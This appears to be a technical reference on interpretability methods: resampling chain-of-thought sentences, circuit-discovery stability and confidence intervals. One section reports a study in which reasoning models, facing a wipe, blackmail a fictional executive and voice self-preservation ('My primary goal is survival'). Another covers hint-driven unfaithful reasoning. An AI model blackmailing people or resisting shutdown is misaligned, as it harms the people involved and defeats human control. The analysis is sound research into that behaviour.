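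Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) warn about both problems in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit*. Null results of this kind are common. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) reports that when single steps were deleted from four models' reasoning about mathematics problems, more than 90% of the steps were dispensable at every level of difficulty. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) attributes similar results to redundancy, since a model can recover the answer from the remaining steps.

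### Counterfactual importance

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, score a sentence $S_i$ by regenerating everything that follows it:

1. Keep the sentence, let the model continue 100 times, and record the final answers, $A_{S_i}$.
2. Remove the sentence and let the model continue 100 times from the text before it. Each continuation begins with a new sentence $T_i$ and ends in an answer $A'_{S_i}$.
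3. Discard the continuations in which $T_i$ means much the same as $S_i$.
4. Compare the two distributions of answers.

The result is the sentence's counterfactual importance:

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\ \|\ p(A_{S_i})\,\big]$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions. It is never negative, so it doesn't show which answer the sentence favoured. A separate model converts each sentence into a list of numbers. Two sentences count as different in meaning ($\not\approx$) if the cosine similarity of their lists is below the median for all pairs of sentences in the data.

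Bogdan and colleagues applied this method to a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, using one correct and one incorrect chain of thought for each of ten hard mathematics problems. The chains averaged 144 sentences, so scoring every sentence of one chain would take about 14,400 continuations. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, by Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, proposes a method that takes much less compute. It scores the parts of one existing chain without generating new ones, so it can't detect whether a removed idea would have returned.

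In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19, because the leading 6 needs only three bits and the other four digits need four each. The model was at first on course to answer 20, counting four bits for every digit. In sentence 13, it proposed converting the number to decimal, and its chance of ending with the right answer rose sharply. When the experimenters made the model answer immediately, sentence 13 seemed unimportant, because the model had not yet done the calculation that sentence started.

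The same difference appeared across the whole data set. Sentences containing calculations had the largest effects with forced answers, while sentences containing plans or doubt mattered more with regenerated text.

Counterfactual importance measures a sentence's total effect, and later sentences are resampled with fresh random draws instead of common random numbers. To estimate direct effects, Bogdan and colleagues kept the text fixed and blocked all later tokens from attending to one sentence. The two measures of one sentence's effect on another had a modest average rank correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart.

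The paper acknowledges that it did not formally examine error correction. Step 3 checks only the first new sentence, so a continuation passes even if the removed idea returns two sentences later.

### Resilience and counterfactual++ importance

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, keep removing the idea until it stays away:

1. Cut the text at the target sentence and let the model write a new continuation.
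2. Find the new sentence closest in meaning to the target.
3. If their similarity is above a threshold, count one return, cut the text at that sentence and generate again from there.
4. Stop when no new sentence is similar enough, or after a set maximum number of rounds.

The number of returns is the sentence's resilience. Macar and colleagues then define "counterfactual++" importance, which uses only continuations in which the idea never appears:

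$$\text{importance++}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid \forall j \ge i:\ T_j \not\approx S_i)\ \|\ p(A_{S_i})\,\big]$$

The only change is that every later sentence $T_j$ must differ from the target, instead of just the first one.

Macar and colleagues tested four reasoning models in the role of an email assistant at a fictional company. The emails reveal that an executive plans to wipe the assistant that day and is having an affair. For each model, they collected 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail and generated 100 continuations per sentence. Another language model sorted the outcomes into six categories, from acceptance to explicit blackmail.

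Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had the lowest resilience in all four models and disappeared after about one to four rounds. Their counterfactual++ importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003. If the chance of blackmail were 50%, that would be a shift of two to four percentage points. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail scored higher. The older measure had given all the categories fairly similar scores.

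Macar and colleagues conclude that the self-preservation sentences are probably rationalisations and not causes of the blackmail. Inserting such sentences also had almost no effect. But the emails about the wipe stayed in the prompt throughout, so the threat of being wiped could still have influenced the model without appearing in its reasoning. Macar and colleagues don't treat the result as definitive either.

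### Which continuations survive?

The formula for counterfactual++ importance has a weakness because continuations in which an idea never returns may be unusual in other ways that affect the outcome.

In an example made up for this reference, an experimenter deletes a sentence that has no effect on the outcome and generates 1,000 continuations. Half of them focus on the affair, and 80% of these end in a threat, whether or not the deleted idea returns. The other half focus on company rules, and 20% of these end in a threat. The idea returns in 90% of the continuations about the affair but only 10% of those about the rules.

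| Continuation dwells on | Total | Ending in a threat | Idea never returns | Of these, ending in a threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The affair | 500 | 400 | 50 | 40 |
| Company rules | 500 | 100 | 450 | 90 |
| Both together | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 130 |

The threat rate is 50% over all the continuations, and would be the same with the sentence left in. Among the survivors, it is 26% (130 out of 500). The counterfactual++ importance is therefore 0.12, at least 40 times the values for self-preservation, even though the sentence doesn't affect the threat rate. With other numbers, selection could instead hide a real effect.

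Selection is likely to be worse for resilient ideas. If an idea returns with the same probability $r$ after every cut, its average number of returns is $r/(1-r)$. With an average of one return, half of the continuations remain in the sample after the first cut. With four returns, 20% remain, and with nine, 10%. In Macar and colleagues' slides from March 2026, the sentences about planning and leverage have higher resilience and importance. We would expect this if these sentences drive the blackmail, but selection could produce the same pattern. The near-zero result for self-preservation is more reliable, since fewer of its continuations drop out and the insertion test doesn't depend on which ones remain.

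The similarity threshold could add to the problem. Macar and colleagues also set it at a median. If they took the median over all pairs of sentences, as Bogdan and colleagues did, half of all pairs count as similar. A long continuation would then almost always contain a match, so the continuations that remain might be the short ones.

A better design would keep every continuation. Whenever the idea returns, the experimenter would resample that sentence until it no longer expresses the idea, then let the model continue. In the example, a continuation about the affair would still be about the affair, so the threat rate would stay at 50%. The difference between this rate and the 26% found after discarding continuations in which the idea returns is the error due to selection.

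The resilience procedure already comes close to this, because it cuts the text where the idea returns and keeps what came before. It would need to cut at the first return instead of the closest match, which can leave an earlier version of the idea in the text. It would also need to count the continuations that reach the maximum number of rounds. How much selection affects the published scores depends on how many of the continuations used to compute them came from repeated cuts and how many needed no cuts because the idea never returned.

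Repeated redrawing may itself disturb the model, because it puts unlikely sentences where the model would normally write the idea. As a control, the experimenter could block an irrelevant idea that returns just as often.

### Sentences that the model could have written

Instead of deleting a sentence, experimenters can replace it or insert a new one. Macar and colleagues call an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have written the new sentence at that point, and off-policy otherwise. They inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail or whistleblowing, for example by expressing doubt or raising an ethical concern. For the off-policy edits, they wrote sentences by hand or took them from another model or from a different chain of thought by the same model. For the on-policy edits, they had the model write many candidates at the chosen point and kept those with the intended meaning.

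The off-policy edits mostly had almost no effect on the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing. The on-policy edits had much larger effects, and some eliminated the behaviour. The two kinds of edit differed less in their immediate effects on the reasoning. In the table, "ignored" means the text just after the insertion continued as if nothing had happened, and "new plan" means it changed direction. In the remaining cases, the model acknowledged the inserted sentence but kept to its plan.

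| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: ignored | Blackmail: new plan | Whistleblowing: ignored | Whistleblowing: new plan | Mathematics: ignored | Mathematics: new plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, other chain | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
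| Resampled in place | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail tests, resampled sentences changed the plan only slightly more often than handwritten ones. In mathematics, the model ignored resampled sentences most often, so the advantage of on-policy edits doesn't hold everywhere. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context.

The resampled sentences may also work better because they are more specific. One of them, "However, that's speculative," followed a passage speculating that the executive's lover might have his passcode, so it is clear what is in doubt. A handwritten sentence used elsewhere, "Actually, I'm not sure about this," is vaguer. Comparing resampled sentences with equally specific handwritten ones would show how much authorship matters.

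Macar and colleagues' explanation is that unfamiliar text triggers error correction. Some independent evidence suggests that models treat their own text differently. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) found that the entropy of chat models' predictions, a measure of their uncertainty, was three to four times lower on the models' own text than on other text. The effect was essentially absent in models with around 2 billion parameters. These results show greater uncertainty on other text, but they don't show that such text triggers error correction.

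von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, observed correction more directly. They disrupted the reasoning of nine models with false facts, wrong steps, random characters and other insertions, and the models usually still reached the right answer. Recovery often involved expressions of doubt such as "wait", and irrelevant or misleading insertions could lengthen the reasoning by more than 200%. An edit can therefore leave the answer unchanged and still have a large effect on the run. Rewording the whole chain so far without changing its meaning made the models express less doubt and give fewer correct answers. All the test problems were ones that every model had already solved, which probably made recovery easier.

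### The influence of a hint after its removal

Influence can also remain in the text after its source is gone. Macar and colleagues gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They selected 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of that answer by more than 10 percentage points. For each, they chose a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

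They then used transplant resampling. They copied the first sentence of the chain into a prompt without the hint, let the model continue 100 times, and counted how often it gave the hinted answer. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. The method resembles activation patching but transfers text instead of activations.

The model usually became more likely to give the hinted answer gradually, without a jump at any one sentence. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint slightly biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model was given the hint.

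*Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning*, an independent follow-up, measures the rise. On 28 of the questions, the original model gave the hinted answer 30.3% of the time with no transplanted text and 99.3% of the time with the whole chain. Transplanting hinted chains into a smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters raised the rate of the hinted answer by 63 percentage points, and transplanting correct chains written without a hint raised the rate of the correct answer by 57 points.

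The similar rise for correct chains matters because Macar and colleagues chose hinted chains that ended in the hinted answer. The model gave that answer about 30% of the time even without a hint, and copying more of one of those unhinted chains would also have raised the answer's rate towards 100%. The rise shows that the text carries the influence forward, but not how much of that influence came from the hint. The experimenters could measure this by transplanting a random sample of hinted chains, whatever their answers, and comparing them with a random sample of unhinted ones.

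### What happens inside the model

Measuring a sentence's effect doesn't identify which heads or layers produced it, or explain why a deleted idea returns. Looped transformers can rebuild deleted content within their internal state. A reasoning model may similarly keep an idea in activations that deleting text doesn't change.

G. and Lindsey found information of this kind in the attention cache. They asked a model to think of a food, supplied the opening of an answer about haggis, and asked whether someone else had written that opening. The model usually said yes. They then replaced the cache entries for the user's request with entries from a request to describe haggis, leaving the answer's text unchanged. Across five topics, the probability of saying yes had been between 0.56 and 0.99. It fell below 0.01 for four topics and to 0.16 for the fifth. The entries for the request therefore contain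 information about the intended topic, and that information would remain after any sentence in the reasoning was deleted. The experiment doesn't show that the model uses those entries to write a deleted idea again.

The internal state can also differ from the written reasoning. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) patched activations from single tokens of a chain of thought into another run, and found that even activations from incorrect chains often contained enough information for the right answer. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a probe could partly predict from the first step whether a chain would go wrong, before any error appeared in the text. Patching activations from correct chains into wrong ones made the output incoherent and reduced accuracy to zero. The paper concludes that the error signal has no causal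 role, but that is too strong, because incoherent output would hide any effect of the signal.

Li and colleagues try to remove the computation behind a step instead of its text. They record the answer the model would give from the reasoning before the step. They then briefly train a copy of the model to make the step unlikely at that point, and score the step by how much this changes the log probability of the recorded answer. The model writes nothing new during this test, so the step can't return. Training away high-scoring steps changed the models' answers much more often than training away low-scoring ones, while accuracy on unrelated questions was similar.

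The training can alter weights throughout the network, so this method doesn't identify the responsible components either. To look for them, an experimenter could patch one attention head or layer at a time at the point where a deleted idea usually returns, and measure how much less often the model writes the idea again.

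## When do repeated analyses give the same attribution?

A search like that would end in a ranked list of heads, and a second team that repeated it might get a different list. In a system with memory, there are four kinds of agreement to check:

- Across random draws: the result survives a new sample of prompts from the same source, or new random numbers for an agent that samples its words.
- Across inputs: the result holds for other kinds of prompts.
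- Across analysts' choices: another reasonable ablation value, output measure or time window gives the same result.
- Across starting states: the result holds whatever the hidden state, cache or memory file contained when the test began.

More data can resolve disagreement across random draws, but not disagreement that comes from the kind of input, the time window or the starting state. If a result changes with the kind of input, the network may work differently on different kinds. If it changes with the time window, the analysts may have asked different questions, as when pulses at steps 1 and 10 ranked the two leaky units in opposite orders. A gate that releases a decaying number gets a different noising score from each starting state, and all of these scores are correct.

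### New samples of similar prompts

Most of the evidence concerns circuit discovery, in which a program scores every connection (edge) between a network's components and keeps the most important ones. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much these scores vary. In GPT-2 small, they computed the exact noising effect of each edge on one prompt at a time. The standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean. With edge attribution patching, a popular shortcut that estimates the effects from gradients, it often exceeded the mean.

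Averaging over 100 independent prompts would reduce an uncertainty of half the mean to a twentieth of the mean, so variation between prompts doesn't by itself prevent repeated analyses from agreeing. Using a cutoff to select edges makes agreement harder. If a circuit keeps every edge that scores above 0.100, a tiny change in the sample can replace an edge at 0.101 with one at 0.099.

Méloux and colleagues tested this by rerunning the whole circuit search on altered sets of prompts, using GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. In the table, overlap is the number of edges two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. Circuit error is the fraction of prompts on which the circuit alone gives a different answer from the full model.

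| Change to the prompts | Average overlap | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled from one dataset, with repeats | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Oddly, resampling reduced agreement the most, though it seems the mildest change. One likely reason is that a resampled dataset contains only about 63% of the original prompts, and repeats fill the remaining places. The last row also isn't fully comparable, because it leaves out one of the three tasks. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 resamplings, and the average circuit here is well below that threshold.

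Changing the search settings could matter even more. On the greater-than task, two settings gave Llama circuits with errors of 0.19 and 0.20. The circuits had 28 and 10 edges and shared only 3. Overlaps were often low on the indirect-object task too, but those circuits disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so their low overlap is weak evidence about the mechanism.

### Different edges that do the same job

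Low overlap matters less if the different circuits are interchangeable. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports that a single task in a language model can have several distinct circuits that are all faithful, sparse and complete. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) shows that the field's criteria don't guarantee a unique explanation. In small networks trained on logical functions, several circuits passed the same tests, as did several interpretations of one circuit. More data would not help to choose between such explanations, whereas instability from small samples should shrink as the samples grow.

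*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether different circuits also behave differently. The task was to copy a repeated sequence, so after "A B C D … A B C", the model should produce "D". The team searched for circuits in five Pythia language models, using words from four frequency bands and a mixed control set. They ran the search three times for each combination of model and word set, which gave 75 circuits.

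Circuits from repeated searches within one band overlapped by 0.39 to 0.80 on average, depending on the model. Circuits from different bands overlapped by only 0.01 to 0.03 less. To test whether this small gap meant that the models handle rare and common words differently, Bayat Makou and colleagues added the edges found in only one band to the core that all five conditions shared. These edges improved accuracy on the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as on the band they came from. In every model but the smallest, the edges that most conditions shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

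They also trained small transformers to follow two rules that relied on different components, and the same tests detected that difference. This is good evidence that several edge lists can describe one copying mechanism. It doesn't rule out very small differences, because the tests couldn't reliably detect advantages smaller than about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points.

The result also depends on a strict test of circuits that keeps only the listed edges. When the experimenters kept every outgoing connection of each selected component, apparent accuracy rose by up to 85 points.

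### When the network itself is inconsistent

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) treats agreement across inputs as a property of the network. Sun scored every edge of Gemma-2-2B on 64 kinds of addition problem, with one to eight digits in each number, and compared the edge rankings. At a rank correlation of 0.6, the problems fell into roughly five groups. Problems with the longer number first were in a different group from those with the longer number second, although the order doesn't affect the answer. The model's accuracy on such mirrored problems sometimes differed by more than 20 points.

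Higher stability isn't always better. Adding parentheses to a logical expression that contains only "not" can't change its value, but the model phi-1.5 used a measurably different circuit with the parentheses, and its performance fell by 40%. If the expression also contains "and", parentheses can change its value, so a good model should compute the two versions differently.

Stability and accuracy are only correlated. Chain-of-thought prompting raised both in two larger models, but it also changes many other things. That test also split one dataset at random, so it measured agreement across random draws, not across kinds of input, as Sun acknowledges.

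### How a claim flipped for 73.2% of pairs

Two analysts can disagree about a circuit's edges and still reach the same conclusion. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026), a companion to the study of agent replays, measured how often the conclusion changes. A fixed program turned each circuit into one of nine claims about whether it lay mainly in early, middle or late layers and whether it was sparse, moderate or distributed.

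Mahale ran the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small under every combination of seven choices:

- the search method
- the ablation method
- the kind of corrupted prompt
- the output measure
- the threshold for circuit size
- the prompt wording
- the random seed, which selected the prompts

Every option came from published code. One of the seven search methods crashed, which left 15,840 combinations, and 7,561 of these produced a circuit. The flip rate is the probability that two of the 7,561, picked at random, give different claims:

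$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N-1)}$$

$N$ is 7,561 and $n_c$ is the number of combinations that gave claim $c$. The most common claim, a distributed circuit in early layers, came from 3,107 combinations, and the next, a sparse circuit in late layers, came from 2,153. The nine counts give a value of 0.732, and the maximum for nine claims is about 0.889.

| What the two analyses have in common | Flip rate |
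|---|---|
| Nothing required | 73.2% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |
| Ablation method | 70.1% |
| Output measure | 59.4% |
| Circuit size | 27.5% |

Circuit size explains much of the headline figure. But the last row makes the claims look more consistent than they are for smaller circuits, because all circuits of 5,000 edges or more gave the same claim. Without those, the flip rate for circuits of equal size is about 45%.

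The 73.2% describes this grid of choices, not the chance that two working analysts would disagree, since analysts would probably favour a few popular settings. Also, 52% of the surviving circuits come from just one of the four output measures. Some options, such as noising and denoising, test different things, so some of the flips are legitimate differences.

Mahale argues that these circuits, unlike the ones in the copying study, are not interchangeable. Whether one circuit was right on a prompt was almost unrelated to whether another was, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is weaker evidence than it sounds when the circuits are accurate, because two circuits that are each right 95% of the time, with unrelated errors, are both right or both wrong on 90.5% of prompts and still have a kappa of zero. Circuits of some sizes were right only about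 half the time, so they had captured little of the task.

The two studies are compatible. Bayat Makou and colleagues used one search method, with a threshold chosen partly for faithfulness, and changed the inputs. Mahale changed the method and the threshold as well.

CIRCUS, a method described in *The Parliament in the Model*, handles disagreement between settings by running the search under many of them and keeping only the edges that appear in more than half. This removes flukes, but it could also remove real backups. If half the settings select one of two interchangeable edges and half select the other, neither has a majority and CIRCUS drops both.

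These circuit scores come from single forward passes of transformers, and each test starts with only a prompt. None of the four studies repeated its measurements on a recurrent network, so they provide no evidence about whether analyses agree when the starting state differs. Analysts of recurrent systems also have to choose when to intervene and for how long, which probably leaves more room for disagreement.

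### Stable and wrong

Mahale's study also shows that agreement can mean little. It compared the circuits with random sets of edges of the same sizes. Random sets of 1,000 edges or more touched every component, so they always gave the same claim and had a flip rate of zero, although they contained no information about the task.

A test can also fail to separate good explanations from bad ones. In a toy example in *poking and editing the circuits*, most candidate circuits passed, probably because extreme patched values pushed the network into the range where its units barely respond to changes.

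Memory can also make an analysis consistently wrong. If a second store rebuilds a unit's content, repeated short pulses on that unit will all show no effect. In his work on agents, Mahale notes that stability and accuracy can fail independently. In his four-step chain, for example, fresh redraws always gave an unused coin flip the same effect as the decisive retrieval. Running the analysis on random components, or on a system with a known mechanism, can expose errors that repetition can't.

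### An interval for a declared population

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, provides a way to put valid error bars on intervention scores. The analyst first declares a distribution of inputs $\mathcal{D}$, a distribution of interventions $\Pi$, and a score $Y$ between 0 and 1. The quantity to estimate is the average score over both distributions:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{(X,I)\sim\mathcal{D}\times\Pi}\,[Y(X,I)]$$

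The resulting claim applies only to this population of tests. In one experiment, Asiaee removed half of the 512 units in a hidden layer of a digit classifier and compared the reduced network with the original under interchange interventions. The two networks agreed in 99.0% of tests when each remaining unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, and in 68.9% when the chance was 50%. Both figures are correct because they describe different populations of tests.

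An ordinary 95% interval is valid only if the analyst fixes the number of tests in advance. Someone who keeps checking and stops at a favourable moment gets many chances to be wrong. Asiaee's simplest remedy divides the permitted error among all possible stopping points. If $\delta = 0.05$ is the total, the interval after $n$ tests may use only

$$\delta_n = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}$$

These amounts add up to 0.05 over all $n$, so the analyst can stop at any time, but the interval is wider. After 1,000 tests, the margin is about 9.5 percentage points, compared with 4.3 for the same kind of interval with a fixed number of tests.

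Another version adapts to how much the scores vary and typically needs 10 to 30 times fewer tests. For a 13-head circuit in GPT-2 small, it needed 102 tests instead of 1,875 to show that the circuit recovered at least 90% of the behaviour. Asiaee also ran 500 simulated evaluations that checked the result after every ten tests, and the 95% intervals contained the true value in 96.6% of them.

The analyst may also test suspected failures more often, provided that each score is weighted to correct for the extra tests. Suppose that one in ten interventions in the declared distribution is risky, and that risky ones always fail while the others never do. If the analyst draws 70% of tests from that distribution and makes the other 30% risky on purpose, 37% of all tests are risky, so the raw failure rate is 37%. Giving each risky test a weight of 0.10/0.37 corrects the estimate to 10%. The analyst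 can change the sampling plan as results come in, but must fix it for each test before seeing that test's score.

The proofs require fresh inputs and a score that depends only on the current input and intervention. Asiaee doesn't discuss tests run without resetting the system's state, but they would break the second requirement. For example, in 10% of fresh runs, an intervention might set off an alarm that stays on until the system is reset. Without resets, the first alarm comes after about ten tests, and every later test scores 1. After 1,000 tests, the average is about 0.99 and the simple 95% interval runs from roughly 0.90 to 1, although the correct value is 0.10.

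Weighting corrects for how interventions were chosen, but not for differences in the system's state at the start of each test. The experimenter therefore has to restore the state before each test, and can include a range of saved starting states in the declared population. If the state can't be reset, each independent run, with its full schedule of interventions, should count as one test.

### How many runs are enough?

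Suppose an agent succeeds about half the time, and an experimenter compares $n$ runs in which a component is ablated with $n$ intact runs. The 95% margin on the difference in success rates is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{n} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5}{n}}$$

With 100 runs per arm, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so a measured drop of 10 points could easily be due to chance. A 5-point margin takes about 770 runs per arm. Even then, a true effect of exactly 5 points would be statistically significant only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 1,570 runs per arm.

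Common random numbers can make this much cheaper. If only 10% of the paired runs end differently, about 150 pairs give a 5-point margin.

Extra continuations from one saved state don't show whether the result holds for other states. If a component's effect has a standard deviation of 20 points across saved states, its average over ten states has a standard error of at least 6.3 points, even with a million continuations from each.

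### Conditions for a repeatable analysis

An analysis that uses several interventions needs six things before anyone can expect to reproduce it.

| Condition | Failure it prevents | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Restore every history-carrying state before each test | Carryover from the previous test | Compare the restored states with the saved ones, then test A, B and A again |
| Record the random draws, software and hardware | Differences that the intervention didn't cause | Replay the original run without an intervention |
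| State the step, the duration and the time of measurement | Different experiments under the same name | Have someone else rebuild the schedule from the description, then shift it by one step |
| Keep patched states plausible | Effects through routes that the network doesn't normally use | Compare patched states with natural ones, and give random components the same test |
| Measure interactions | Single scores that mispredict joint effects | Compare the effect of changing two components with the sum of their separate effects |
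| Hold some interventions back | High scores that were only luck | Predict the results of new tests before running them |

Recorded draws don't remove the differences that varying batch sizes cause on a server. In the Thinking Machines Lab test, those differences disappeared once the engineers used routines whose arithmetic doesn't depend on batch size.

Estimating an interaction between two components takes more runs than estimating a single effect because it requires comparing four conditions instead of two. With success rates near 50%, a margin of error of 5 percentage points takes about 1,540 runs per condition, or more than 6,000 in total for one pair. Testing every pair is rarely realistic, so it makes sense to start with components that share a memory or may back each other up.

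Held-back tests matter most after a wide search. Suppose none of 144 heads has any effect, and an experimenter compares 100 ablated runs with 100 separate intact runs for each head. The head with the largest measured improvement would typically show a gain of about 19 points, but a fresh test of that head would usually give a result much closer to zero.

In a system with memory, the held-out set should include new timings, combinations and starting states as well as new prompts. For example, if a gate acts only when it writes a memory at step 3, disabling it at step 3 should impair performance whatever the memory held before, and disabling it at step 10 should change nothing.
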